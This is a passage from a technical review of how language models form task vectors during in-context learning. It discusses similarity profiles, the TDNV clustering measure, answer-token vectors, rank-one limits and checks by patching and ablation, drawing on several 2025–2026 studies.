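Each row peaks at the k used to build its reference, much as a fixed reference peaks at its own layer. On its own, the last row would therefore look like a task representation forming, and the first like one decaying. Building references from several values of k makes this effect visible. If references from k = 8, 16 and 32 all give the same curve, the direction has probably stopped changing by k = 8.

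The noise explanation instead predicts that all the curves rise, whichever k the reference came from. Averaging 100 one-demonstration prompts removes nearly all the noise from the reference, so a reference from k = 1 is almost the same vector as one from k = 16. Even the k = 1 reference would then be closer to individual states at k = 16 than to individual states at k = 1.

The second coordinate in this example might also encode prompt length, which grows with k, rather than anything about the task. Centring separately at each k removes this length component if it is the same for all tasks. A more direct control is to compare prompts of equal length, for example sixteen different demonstrations against four demonstrations repeated four times each. With s = 4 and q = 0, the noise formula predicts 0.89 for the first prompt and 0.71 for the second.

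### Compression and expansion across layers

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, carried out a more complete version of this analysis. (They later renamed the paper *From Compression to Expression*.) Instead of comparing states with a reference vector, they measured how tightly the states of each task cluster relative to the distance between tasks. For T tasks at one layer, their score is

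$$\mathrm{TDNV} = \sum_{t}\sum_{t' \neq t} \frac{\mathrm{var}_t + \mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar h_t - \bar h_{t'} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h_t$ is the average state for task t at the last separator and $\mathrm{var}_t$ is the variance within the task. TDNV stands for task-distance normalised variance. Low values mean compact, well-separated clusters. The formula adds up 20 terms for five tasks and 90 for ten, so comparing studies requires dividing by the number of terms.

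TDNV is closely related to the centred cosine. If the task parts are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared distance between two tasks' averages is 2. If R is the average term in the sum, the variance within a task is then 2R, and the cosine with the task part is $1/\sqrt{1 + 2R}$. In the noise example, R falls from 2 at k = 1 to 0.5 at k = 4, which again gives cosines of 0.45 and 0.71. TDNV has two advantages. Subtracting averages cancels any offset the prompts share, and the score needs no reference from a particular layer or k. But like the cosine, it can't distinguish a stronger task part from less noise, since either lowers the ratio.

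Most experiments used DeepSeek-Coder-7B, with 100 prompts per task and 15 demonstrations per prompt. Five tasks mapped a letter to a letter (copy, next, previous, two ahead, uppercase), and five extracted something from a list, such as its last item or length. The letter tasks shared their queries, so only the demonstrations distinguished them.

TDNV fell through the early layers, reached a minimum in the middle and rose again towards the output. Patching the task vector worked best at about the layer where TDNV was lowest. In later layers, patching became less effective, while the right answers began to appear in the logit lens. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as compression of the demonstrations into a task representation, followed by expansion as the model applies it to the query. They found the same U shape in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

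The curve doesn't depend on a reference layer, so the minimum can't be an artefact of one. Checkpoints from the training of Amber-6.7B provide a further control, since the curve was flat with random weights and the U shape deepened during training. The minimum is therefore considerably better evidence of a middle-layer task representation than a peak in similarity to a middle-layer vector.

More demonstrations lowered TDNV at every layer. To find out why, Jiang and colleagues split the state of prompt i at the most compressed layer into three parts:

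$$h_i(k) = \mu(\infty) + \big[\mu(k) - \mu(\infty)\big] + \big[h_i(k) - \mu(k)\big].$$

Here μ(k) is the task's average state with k demonstrations, and μ(∞) is the limit it would approach as k grows. The first bracket, which they call bias, is the difference between μ(k) and μ(∞). The second is the difference between one prompt's state and μ(k), and its average squared length is the variance.

As the number of examples k grew, the average state moved from the zero-shot state, which is the same for all tasks with the same query, towards a different limit for each task. Its distance from that limit and the variance both fell roughly as 1/k, while the distance between tasks approached a constant. So in these experiments the curve rises partly because the states acquire a task component and partly because they become less noisy. The squared distance of the average from its limit falls as 1/k²,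 faster than the variance, so noise accounts for a growing share of what still separates a prompt's state from its limit.

The bias estimate has a similar reference problem, because no experiment can measure μ(∞) directly. If the average state at the largest k is used in its place, the distance falls to zero at that k by construction.

Patching provides some evidence that the noise affects behaviour. Average task vectors gave higher accuracy than vectors from single prompts, even though averaging also mixed different queries. The accuracy of the average vectors also improved with k, which noise alone wouldn't easily explain.

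Jiang and colleagues also derive the two trends for a single layer of simplified (linear) attention. In this model, the average output is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}\,\mu(0) + \frac{k}{k+1}\,\mu(\infty),$$

so the task part reaches 0.50 of its final strength at k = 1, 0.80 at k = 4 and 0.94 at k = 16. One might expect the centred cosine to rise faster than the noise formula predicts. It doesn't. The squared length of the example noise is $sk/(k+1)^2$, and dividing by the squared task part, $k^2/(k+1)^2$, gives s/k. If we ignore variation between queries, the cosines are again exactly 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89. The task part has nearly doubled, and only the projection reveals it.

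The proof assumes that the demonstrations are independent draws and treats their contributions as independent. But each contribution also depends on the query, so adding demonstrations won't average out the variation between queries. The model also omits the residual connection, which would preserve the query's own state.

To test the independence assumption, Jiang and colleagues lengthened prompts either with new demonstrations or by repeating existing ones. New demonstrations raised accuracy and lowered TDNV, while repeated ones left both largely unchanged. This rules out prompt length as the main cause of the fall in TDNV, but it doesn't show that repetition leaves the task part unchanged. In the one-layer model, repetition strengthens the task part and the noise by the same factor, so TDNV doesn't change.

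*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) shows the noise more directly. For eight semantic relations, with 50 sets of demonstrations each, it subtracts each query's zero-shot coordinates from its few-shot coordinates and plots the difference in two dimensions. With one demonstration, the points scatter widely. As the number of demonstrations, k, increases, the scatter shrinks and its centre stabilises, mostly between k = 1 and k = 4, with smaller changes up to k = 10. Averaging independent noise would produce a similar pattern, since the noise's typical length would fall by half from k = 1 to k = 4 and by only another 18% of its original value by k = 10. But the centres also move, so averaging doesn't fully explain these results either.

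### How individual examples add up

The noise formula treats the hidden state as an equally weighted average of separate contributions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, using head-based function vectors in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

They isolated each example's contribution by blocking the last separator's attention to everything except that example and the query. They then tried to reconstruct the full function vector as a weighted sum of these contributions. The weights depended only on an example's position and were the same for all prompts in a batch. In the main results, for Gemma 2 2B, the reconstruction had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector. Adding the reconstruction to prompts without demonstrations restored most of the accuracy that the real vector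 restored. A preliminary test with 20 demonstrations gave cosine similarities between 0.85 and 0.97.

This result was not guaranteed, even though attention always outputs a weighted sum. The attention weights depend on the whole prompt, so blocking some examples could have changed how the model processed the rest.

The baseline matters more for interpreting the 0.925. When Wang and colleagues used contributions from the wrong prompts, the cosine was still often 0.80 to 0.85. Much of a function vector is therefore common to many prompts, and the correct examples account for the smaller remainder. Without centring, however, some of the common part may have nothing to do with the task.

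The equal weights fit less well. For five country-capital pairs, the fitted weights in Gemma 2 2B were 0.17, 0.36, 0.23, 0.19 and 0.18. If the contributions are equally strong and their noise is independent, examples with weights $w_i$ suppress noise as well as

$$n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted ones. Here n is 4.6, close to the full five.

n was much lower when some examples were ambiguous. In a capitalisation task, "Jupiter → Jupiter" is ambiguous because it also fits simple copying, whereas "indigo → Indigo" does not. When only the second and fourth of five examples were unambiguous, the weights were 0.18, 0.51, 0.00, 0.48 and −0.09, and n was 2.2, so the five examples reduced the noise about as much as two would have. A curve plotted against the number of examples can therefore overstate how much evidence the model uses.

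These weights also depend on interactions between examples. Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary model with one in which the examples couldn't attend to each other. In an ambiguous past-tense task with ten demonstrations, three of them unambiguous, the interactions raised the unambiguous examples' share of attention from 32% to 61%. Jiang and colleagues' results are also evidence against equal weights, since a wrong demonstration late in the prompt did more damage than one near the start.

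The interactions can affect the function vector by changing where the heads attend or by changing what each example contributes. Wang and colleagues enabled each effect separately, added the resulting vectors to zero-shot prompts and measured accuracy. The change in attention improved accuracy by at least five percentage points in 146 of 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task and prompt arrangement, and the change in what each example contributes did so in 56. For ordinary tasks, the counts were 37 and 17 out of 90.

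The change in content still matters for the similarity curve because it changes the vector's direction. With the attention pattern held fixed, average function vectors with and without the interactions typically had a cosine above 0.9 at three demonstrations. The cosine fell steadily at five and ten, and ranged from about 0.75 to 0.98 across all settings. Averaging over prompts removes most example noise, so these are probably real changes in direction that grow with the number of demonstrations. The changes may be smaller or larger in full hidden states, which contain much more than the outputs of the selected heads.

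### When neighbouring vectors look the same

In *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning*, Chung, Song and colleagues (2026) built a function vector in LLaMA-2-7B for each number of demonstrations, k, from 4 to 10. They then computed the cosine similarity between the vectors for consecutive values of k, which approached 1 as k increased. They conclude that the vector converges to a stable direction.

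Small steps don't guarantee convergence, however. Suppose the vector turns by 60/k degrees between k and k + 1 examples, always in the same direction. The cosine between neighbouring vectors rises from 0.97 (4 and 5 examples) to 0.99 (9 and 10). The steps from 4 to 10 add up to 60 degrees, so the vectors at 4 and 10 have a cosine of only 0.50. By k = 100, the vector turns another 141 degrees. It never settles, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

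Real function vectors probably don't behave this badly, and Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the average state does approach a limit. Showing that function vectors do too would require comparing centred vectors for every pair of k values, including values well above 10. Matsutani and colleagues' measure has the same limitation, because it also compares consecutive numbers of demonstrations, using the subspaces that their probes identified.

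Chung and colleagues also compared vectors from single prompts, each with 0 to 10 demonstrations, to the average function vector for the task. On news and emotion classification, prompts that the model answered incorrectly tended to have vectors less similar to the average. This pattern was much weaker on three multiple-choice datasets, so similarity to an average vector may track success on only some tasks.

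### Merging clusters in ordering tasks

In *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025) examined much longer prompts, with 10 to 100 demonstrations. The tasks were to judge whether one whole number is less than another, whether one binary string is less than another, and whether one number divides another. For each number of demonstrations k, they took Llama 3's hidden state at the arrow for ten queries that followed the same demonstrations.

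They plotted the states with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The states for each number of demonstrations, k, formed a fairly separate cluster up to about k = 30. The clusters then began to overlap, from k = 40 for "less than", beyond k = 60 for divisibility and later still for binary strings. They generally merged more slowly in Pythia-2.8B.

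In each plot, the clusters that merge come from different values of k for a single task, so the merging does not contradict the finding that tasks become easier to tell apart as k grows. If the task vector settles, the states at k = 80 and k = 90 should become indistinguishable. Showing whether "less than" and divisibility also become indistinguishable would require both tasks in one plot.

The design also makes some merging inevitable. Each larger set of demonstrations extends the smaller one, so the prompts for k = 90 and k = 100 share 90 examples. If the examples were independent draws, the squared distance between the average noise at $k_1$ and at a larger $k_2$ would be $s(1/k_1 - 1/k_2)$, which is s/20 between 10 and 20 demonstrations but only s/900 between 90 and 100. Variation between the ten queries doesn't shrink this way, so it would eventually blur any boundary between neighbouring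 clusters. Using fresh demonstrations for every prompt would give a fairer test.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the merging to a limit on what attention can learn from examples. They prove that, for linear attention, the combined effect of the demonstrations is a matrix whose rank can't exceed either the number of demonstrations, k, or the model's width, d. As stated, the limit applies only once k exceeds d. Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096, so the limit can't explain clusters that merge at 40 or 60 demonstrations. They also trained a small transformer with d = 16 on linear regression, and its performance levelled off at about 16 examples. But any good method would level off there, because 16 examples are enough to solve for 16 unknown coefficients, apart from a little noise.

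These tasks differ most from the letter tasks in accuracy. In separate tests with written instructions, extra demonstrations brought no visible improvement on "less than" in the open models, and most of them never learned the relation reliably. Task vectors can weaken in long contexts in some small trained models. A vector that stops changing as examples are added isn't necessarily a good one, since a reference from k = 100 could closely match the states at k = 60 in a model that still gets many of the comparisons wrong.

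## Cases where one task vector misses the task information

A similarity profile measures one vector at one position, the last separator. A model can do a task without forming a complete task vector there. The task information may stay at the answers of the individual demonstrations, or appear only while the model writes its own answer. In these cases, the profile can stay low even though the model does the task well. The profile can also be high when the vector identifies the task but doesn't contain enough information to do it.

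### Rules that stay with the demonstrations

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, compared knowledge tasks with categorisation tasks. In a knowledge task, such as naming capitals, the model probably learned the answers in training. In a categorisation task, the demonstrations define an arbitrary rule, for example that strings of more than five characters get the answer 1 and all others get 0. The demonstration "cat is 0" reveals little about this rule, because it fits many others. (The word "is" serves as the separator.)

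The experiments used two kinds of patch. The first was the usual task vector, copied from the last separator of a normal prompt into a prompt with only a query. The second consisted of the hidden states at the answer tokens, such as "Beijing" or "0", copied into the same positions of a prompt with different demonstrations and random answers. The paper calls these states local task vectors because each belongs to one demonstration.

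The table gives some of the accuracies at the best layer. In the last two columns, the first number is for vectors from single prompts and the second for vectors averaged over prompts. Randomly guessing 0 or 1 would score 0.50 on the categorisation tasks.

| Model and task | Demonstrations | Last-separator vector | Answer-token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, capitals | 0.86 | 0.83, 0.92 | 0.80, 0.83 |
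| LLaMA-7B, a person's religion | 0.87 | 0.49, 0.71 | 0.80, 0.92 |
| LLaMA-7B, length of random strings | 0.80 | 0.55, 0.56 | 0.65, 0.61 |
| LLaMA-7B, length of simple strings | 0.79 | 0.49, 0.63 | 0.66, 0.58 |
| Pythia-6.9B, length of random strings | 0.69 | 0.53, 0.55 | 0.49, 0.51 |
| Vicuna-7B, comparing two coordinates | 0.57 | 0.59, 0.80 | 0.57, 0.52 |

On random strings in LLaMA-7B, the answer-token vectors did better than the last-separator vector from single prompts, as expected. They recovered half of the accuracy above chance, compared with a sixth for the last-separator vector. On capitals, both kinds of vector worked well.

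Some results don't fit this division between the two kinds of task, however. Religion is a knowledge task, yet the answer-token vectors did much better on it. With simple strings, averaging brought the last-separator vector to within 0.03 of the best answer-token result. In Pythia-6.9B, the answer-token vectors were no better than guessing on random strings. In Vicuna-7B, the averaged last-separator vector beat even the demonstrations at comparing two coordinates. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works consistently across tasks and models.

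In the capital task, the answer-token vectors worked best in layers 6 to 10 and the last-separator vector in layers 12 to 15. This suggests that each answer token first collects information from its own demonstration, and that the last separator then combines this information. In the string-length task, the last-separator vector stayed near chance, so Zheng and colleagues found no sign that the last separator combines the information there.

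When the answer-token states were also erased, accuracy on capitals held up until none were left, while accuracy on string length fell gradually. This could reflect redundancy more than a difference in mechanism, since one remaining capital is enough to identify the task, but finding a length threshold takes more than one string.

The two patches differ in position, number of vectors and prompt. The last-separator patch inserts a single vector into a prompt that contains no answers, while the other typically inserts eight vectors into a prompt full of random zeros and ones. When the last-separator vector failed on categorisation, the model often produced something other than 0 or 1, which counted as wrong, so part of the failure may be about the answer format. Patching that vector into the prompt with random answers would help distinguish a format problem from a missing rule.

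An answer-token vector might also contain only its own demonstration (a short string with answer 0), not the rule. The states clustered most clearly by string length at layer 2. Removing the length information greatly reduced accuracy in the early layers but made little difference from about layer 13. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the later states hold a more abstract summary. Another possibility is that the length information has already reached the last separator by layer 13, in which case removing it would be too late to affect accuracy.

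Their account also fits poorly with one of their own results. They suggest that answer-token vectors become alike in knowledge tasks but stay different in categorisation tasks, where averaging would lose information. Yet when they averaged the vectors across a prompt's demonstrations, LLaMA-7B scored 0.00 on all five knowledge tasks and 0.38 to 0.66 on categorisation. A simpler explanation is that the average of "Beijing", "Tokyo" and "Ottawa" resembles no real answer, whereas the categorisation prompts contain only two answer tokens.

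### Measuring at the answer tokens

Because of these results, a similarity profile should cover the answer tokens as well as the last separator. This requires no extra runs, and one prompt with 16 demonstrations gives the values for every k from 1 to 16. The reference vectors for the answer-token states should also come from answer tokens, since a reference from the last separator would differ from those states simply because the token is different.

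The controls need more care at the answer tokens than at the last separator, where every prompt has the same token. "Beijing" and "cold" already have different vectors before the first layer, so the answer tokens distinguish capitals from antonyms without any in-context learning. Shuffling the answers among the demonstrations is therefore a particularly useful control.

For categorisation, a good mismatched task is the reversed rule, with the same strings and the same two answers. Suppose that the first coordinate of an answer-token state is 1 for the answer "1" and −1 for "0", and that the second is 1 for a long string and −1 for a short one. The states are then:

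| Rule | Long string | Short string | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long strings get 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Long strings get 0 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The two rules have the same average vector over all answers, so a reference made from that average would not distinguish them. Using a separate reference for each answer solves this. For the answer "1", the two rules give the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1).

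This contrast would also appear if each state recorded only its own demonstration. To test whether a state also records earlier demonstrations, one can keep the last demonstration the same and change the ones before it. For example, "Cat is 0" could follow demonstrations of the length rule or of a rule that gives 1 to strings beginning with "m". Any systematic difference between the hidden states at that "0" must come from the earlier demonstrations.

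If Zheng and colleagues are right, the task contrast for capitals should rise first at the answer tokens and some layers later at the last separator. For string length, the contrast with the reversed rule should rise only at the answer tokens. The contrast with capitals could still be large at the last separator, because the model is preparing to output a digit instead of a city. A profile that used only capitals as the mismatched task would therefore miss the failure. These are predictions, since Zheng and colleagues measured patching accuracy, not cosine similarity.

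High similarity at an additional position doesn't prove that the model uses the task information there. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the other formatting tokens of their question-and-answer prompts and applied them to the colon before the answer. For tasks with a single output, the classifiers identified the task perfectly. The tokens evidently share a way of encoding the task, although patching most of them restores almost nothing.

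### Answers with several parts

Most task-vector experiments use one-word answers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on a much broader set of 3,096 tasks, which they built from Alpaca, a dataset of written instructions. Because many of the tasks have no single right answer, another language model scored the responses from 0 to 10 for format and correctness.

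Patching each layer on 1,000 of the tasks worked best at layer 15, but even there the average correctness was below 3. Correctness peaked clearly at that layer for tasks such as classifying and converting, but was nearly flat across layers for editing and describing. A flat curve may mean that the patch had little effect at any layer, leaving the score the model gets without it, so it doesn't show that all layers contain the task equally.

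With the task vector, the model correctly turned "It's crucial to save water" into the command "Save water." When the task was to label a banana, a pen and a shark by type, it only repeated the three words in different orders. Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores, so the vector often seems to convey what kind of answer to give but not how to find it.

Tikhonov and colleagues suspected that complex tasks need a separate vector for each part. To test this, they had the model turn descriptions of cars into records with three fields, such as color: red, city: Sydney and model: Cullinan. They patched layer 15 with either the usual vector, taken from the arrow before the record, or a different vector at each step, taken from the matching punctuation mark in the last demonstration. The table gives the average probability of the correct next token over 100 cases.

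| Next token | No patch | Vector from the arrow | Vector from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The car's colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The car's city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car's model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The vector from the arrow had essentially no effect. The results for field names are weak evidence for separate task vectors, because the names are the same in every record and the patched state may just contain the next word. The results for values are more informative. In one case, a vector taken just before "green" in the demonstration led the model to write "red", the colour of the new car, so the vector seems to represent the task of finding the colour rather than a particular colour.

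Li and colleagues found much the same in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with chains of tasks, such as translating one word and then giving the antonym of another. The vector from the colon before the answer restored only the first task. When they patched this vector at the comma before a later output, accuracy on that output was at most 0.4%, compared with 20 to 46% for vectors from the matching commas. Even the higher accuracy is below that for the same tasks on their own, so the model may need information from the colon and the comma together.

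A profile measured only at the arrow or colon could look normal in all these cases. The reference would contain whatever the model usually represents at that token, perhaps just the first step, and other prompts of the same task would match it. Finding the later steps requires measuring at the tokens where they begin, with references from those same tokens. The output so far is a confound at those tokens. For instance, after the word "city", the model gives the right city a probability of 0.54 without any patch. Running the same partial output without demonstrations would provide a baseline.

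Task vectors can also fail on tasks with one-word answers. Li and colleagues included two counting tasks, in which the model is given a list such as "snake, gold, indigo" and must count the colours in one task and the fruits in the other. More demonstrations improved accuracy substantially in all three Gemma models, but vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of it. Counting may require intermediate steps that one vector can't restart. The patch also overwrites anything that earlier layers had computed about the query at that position, so the task vector may still contain the task information despite the failure.

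### What a single demonstration can't convey

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* offers an explanation for some of these failures. Its conjecture is that an inserted task vector acts like one representative demonstration, which the model distils from the original ones. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* derives this from a simplified transformer with linear attention. Up to a scaling factor, a single layer of that model answers a query x with Wx, where

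$$W = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$$

and the demonstrations have inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$. The answer is a sum of the demonstrated outputs, each weighted by the dot product of its input with the query.

A task vector combines the demonstrations into a single one, with input $x_* = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and output $y_* = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$ for some weights $\beta_i$. The matrix that maps a query to its answer is then $W = y_* x_*^\top$, which has rank one, so the answer to every query is a multiple of $y_*$.

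This is a problem for a task that swaps upper and lower case. Let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1), and take the demonstrations a → A and A → a. Used separately, they give the correct map. Blended with equal weights, they become a single demonstration with input (1, 1) and output (1, 1):

$$W_{\text{separate}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{blended}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

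The blended map sends both letters to (1, 1), which is equally close to "a" and "A". This would determine which letter the model writes but not its case.

Other weights wouldn't help, because a rank-one map can swap two vectors only if they are equal or negatives of each other. If the map sends x to y and y back to x, both must be multiples of the same vector, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the map again gives x = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1.

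Llama-7B behaved much as the example predicts. With ten demonstrations, it scored 1.00 on converting letters to upper case, converting them to lower case and swapping between the two. With the task vector, it scored 0.91 and 0.99 on the two one-way conversions but only 0.55 on the swap, where most of its errors were the right letter in the wrong case. The vector also worked for copying the input (0.98) and, less well, for antonyms (0.73, against 0.83 with demonstrations).

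Other two-way tasks are harder to interpret. With the vector, the model scored 0.35 on translating between English and French in whichever direction the query required, but it scored only 0.54 with the demonstrations. The success on antonyms also only weakly supports the theory, which would need opposite words to have opposite vectors. The model may instead have learned "antonym" as one relation that works both ways.

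The rank-one argument can't apply literally to a full language model, because it would imply that the model can't name a different capital for every country. The layers after the patch are nonlinear and can use knowledge in the model's weights. The conjecture is more plausible as a claim about how much task information the vector gives those layers. In Llama-13B, a vector from ten demonstrations beat one ordinary demonstration on four of five groups of tasks, including translation (74% against 58%), so if the vector acts as a single demonstration, it would have to be an unusually good one.

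If one vector conveys only one demonstration, several vectors should convey more. In the case example, adding a second blend with weights 1 and −1 to the equal blend restores the correct map, up to a factor of two. The researchers tried a similar idea by replacing the state at every arrow of a prompt instead of only the last. With four demonstrations, this raised accuracy on two-way tasks from 70.4% to 72.5%, a small improvement in the predicted direction.

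Cosine similarity could easily miss this kind of failure. Suppose that, after centring, the vectors for "to upper case" and "to lower case" are perpendicular and equally long, and the vector for the swap task lies halfway between them. Its cosine with each is 0.71, but its cosine with a reference built from swap prompts is 1, even though it doesn't specify which case to convert to. Separating the prompts by query would help show whether the model has worked out the target case. If the states for lower-case queries have a higher cosine with the upper-case reference than with the lower-case one, the model has inferred it from the query, and averaging over queries had hidden this.

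### Small models with a known location

In a pretrained language model, nobody knows in advance where the task information should be, so it is hard to tell whether a similarity profile has found the right place. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* used small models for more control, training transformers from scratch on three families of tasks and patching each layer to find the best layer. The prompts had no separator, and the task vectors formed at the output tokens, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

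The best layer depended on the task. For linear regression, in which the model has to infer six weights from examples, it was usually the second of three layers. For a sinusoidal version of the same problem, it was the third of six. For a third task, inferring a and b in (ax + b) mod 1000, it was most often the fifth.

Task vectors also worked less well in deeper models. On linear regression, the three-layer model had a mean squared error of about 0.25 with the task vector, compared with 1.2 for guessing. In models with five or six layers, patching any single layer gave an error close to that of guessing, although the models could still do the task from demonstrations. The researchers suggest that deeper models spread the task information over several layers, or compute the solution directly without first storing the task.

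The vectors could also get worse with more examples. In some of the regression models, patching worked best after about four examples and then fell back to the level of guessing, while accuracy with the full prompt stayed good. Limiting attention to the last few tokens kept the vectors usable with more examples but somewhat reduced ordinary accuracy. So when similarity falls as k increases, the task information may have moved from one token to the wider context rather than been lost.

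To make the location predictable, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

$$\sum_i \Big[\, \ell\big(M(P_i),\, y_{i+1}\big) + \ell\big(M(x_{\text{test}};\, h_i^{l}),\, y_{\text{test}}\big) \Big].$$

The first term is the usual error on the next output, given a prompt $P_i$ with i examples. To compute the second, the training procedure copies the state $h_i^l$ from layer l after example i into a prompt with only a new query, and measures the error on that prompt. The second term penalises the model unless $h_i^l$ can replace the examples. The researchers choose l before training.

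The experiments used eight-layer models with l set to 1, 3, 5 or 7. Without the extra term, patching accuracy was close to chance. Adding the term raised it almost to the accuracy of the full prompt, provided l was an intermediate or late layer. Accuracy with the full prompt stayed about the same.

These models would make a good test of the similarity profile. One could train models with l set to 3, 5 and 7, and have someone who doesn't know the settings try to infer them from the profiles. The analysis would have to use same-layer references or the full layer-by-layer matrix, because a fixed reference from layer 5 peaks at layer 5 whatever l is. The ordinary eight-layer model could be used to check for false positives. If its profile has an equally convincing peak, then such a peak doesn't show that a usable task vector exists.

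The modular task suits this test because its nine combinations of a and b provide mismatched tasks with the same inputs. Regression allows a finer check because its weights vary continuously, and the similarity should be lower the more two tasks' weights differ.

The imposed layer is an imperfect ground truth because the extra loss doesn't stop the task from appearing before layer l, and the residual stream can carry it to later layers. The loss also doesn't force the model to rely on the vector when the examples are available. The fairest comparison is probably between the first layer with high task contrast and the first layer where patching works. If the profile fails even in this setting, there would be little reason to trust it in a large language model.

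Yan and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of rolls from biased dice. These models can be used to test for the opposite error, in which the similarity is low even though the model can do the task. For dice from the training set, the hidden state is close to a mixture of the known task vectors. Models trained on enough different dice can also predict rolls of new dice well by tracking how often each number has come up, but they represent these counts in directions nearly perpendicular to the known task vectors. The cosine with every existing reference could then be near zero even though the predictions are good. References built from rolls of the new die should avoid this.

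Yan and colleagues also describe a task that has no suitable reference vector. A string of 20 balanced brackets is hidden among random tokens, and the correct continuation depends on all the preceding brackets. The hidden states for one string don't converge to a common vector, even in long contexts. One can still average them and compute a cosine, so the code would give no warning. The main sign of the problem would be that the variance within the task stays high as the context grows.

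## Testing the profile by changing the hidden states

A hidden state can point along the task vector even if that direction has no effect on the answer. Suppose the centred state is (1, 1) for one task and (−1, −1) for another, and the later layers use only the second coordinate. With (1, 0) as the reference vector, the task contrast is large, with a matched similarity of 0.71 and a mismatched similarity of −0.71. Yet setting the first coordinate to zero would leave every answer the same. Baselines and control prompts cannot reveal this because they don't change what the later layers receive.

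In real models, similarity can be a weak guide to what an intervention will do. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* replaces the answer-token states of one task with those of another, for 56 ordered pairs of tasks. The correlation between the similarity of two tasks' states and the success of the swap was 0.31, so similarity accounted for about a tenth of the variance. (The swap was at layer 8 and the similarity came from layer 12, which may have weakened the relationship.)

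### Patching at every layer

The natural first test is to repeat the task-vector patch at every layer and plot the accuracy next to the similarity profile. To make tasks comparable, one can express the accuracy at layer ℓ as a share of what the demonstrations add:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\text{patched}_\ell - \text{zero-shot}}{\text{few-shot} - \text{zero-shot}}.$$

At the best layer, the LLaMA 13B results of Hendel and colleagues give 0.97 for capitals and 0.62 for French to English.

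The patch should match the type of reference. For a same-layer profile, the state copied into layer 8 should come from layer 8 of a few-shot prompt. For a fixed reference from layer 15, the matching test inserts that one vector at each layer in turn. In this second test, the vector may work at layer 8 even if no ordinary prompt ever produces it there, because the residual stream will carry it up to layer 15 unless something erases it.

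Patching accuracy also falls at late layers, even if the task information remains, because states copied from those layers already contain much of the dummy query's answer. Adding the difference between few-shot and zero-shot states to the current state, instead of overwriting it, keeps the real query but requires choosing how much to scale the difference.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, new families of prompts and control patches that use unrelated states. Two control patches seem most useful here. Patching in a state from another task with the same format shows how much of the gain comes from the format. Patching in a zero-shot state from a different query shows how much damage the overwriting does by itself.

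The exact peak layer is also uncertain when there are few prompts. With 50 prompts, an accuracy of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±0.11, so a patching peak at layer 14 and a similarity peak at layer 17 may well be compatible.

*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) studies how system prompts change a model's computation. It ranks layers by how much the prompt changes their representations, then replaces the states in the five most and five least affected layers with states from a run without the prompt. A model passes if patching the most affected layers changes the output more than patching the least affected ones, by a margin of 0.01. However, patching the most affected layers also changes the states more, so a larger effect on the output is partly guaranteed. For task vectors, one could choose the layers using one set of tasks, patch on another set, and compare layers where the patch changes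 the state by a similar amount.

### Removing the component along the reference

Patching a zero-shot prompt can't show whether the model relies on the vector when it has demonstrations. To test this, one can run few-shot prompts and remove the component of the hidden state along the reference. Let $\hat r$ be the centred reference scaled to length 1 and μ the average state over tasks at the same layer and k. The edited state is

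$$h' = h - \big[(h-\mu)\cdot\hat r\big]\,\hat r.$$

This sets the component to its average over tasks, because setting it to zero could push the state far outside its normal range if all prompts share a large offset in that direction.

Removing a random direction is too weak a control, because the direction is nearly perpendicular to the state, so removing it barely changes the state. Fairer controls are removing another task's reference direction or subtracting a random vector with the same length as the component removed in the real test.

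If accuracy drops much more than in these controls, the model's performance probably depends on something in that direction. The errors help identify what it is. Spanish words in place of French ones suggest that the edit disrupted information about the target language, while fragments of text suggest more general damage.

A small drop in accuracy is harder to interpret because the same information may exist in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examines this in models trained on parity and on S₃, the group of permutations of three objects. In the small models, removing the single direction found by a linear probe lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%, but a new probe could still read the target from what remained. The paper proposes fitting a probe, removing its direction, and repeating on the remainder until no linear probe beats chance, then removing all of those directions from the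 running model.

Even this procedure gave mixed results. In one case, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's score to 0.514, against a chance level of 0.5, but did not hurt the model's performance. The model may have used information that a linear probe can't detect. In other cases, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions in a layer only 128 wide, where removing a random subspace of the same size was also destructive. In larger models, with 130 and 160 million parameters, removing the directions eliminated most of the performance on parity, but the probes often still scored above chance when the procedure stopped.

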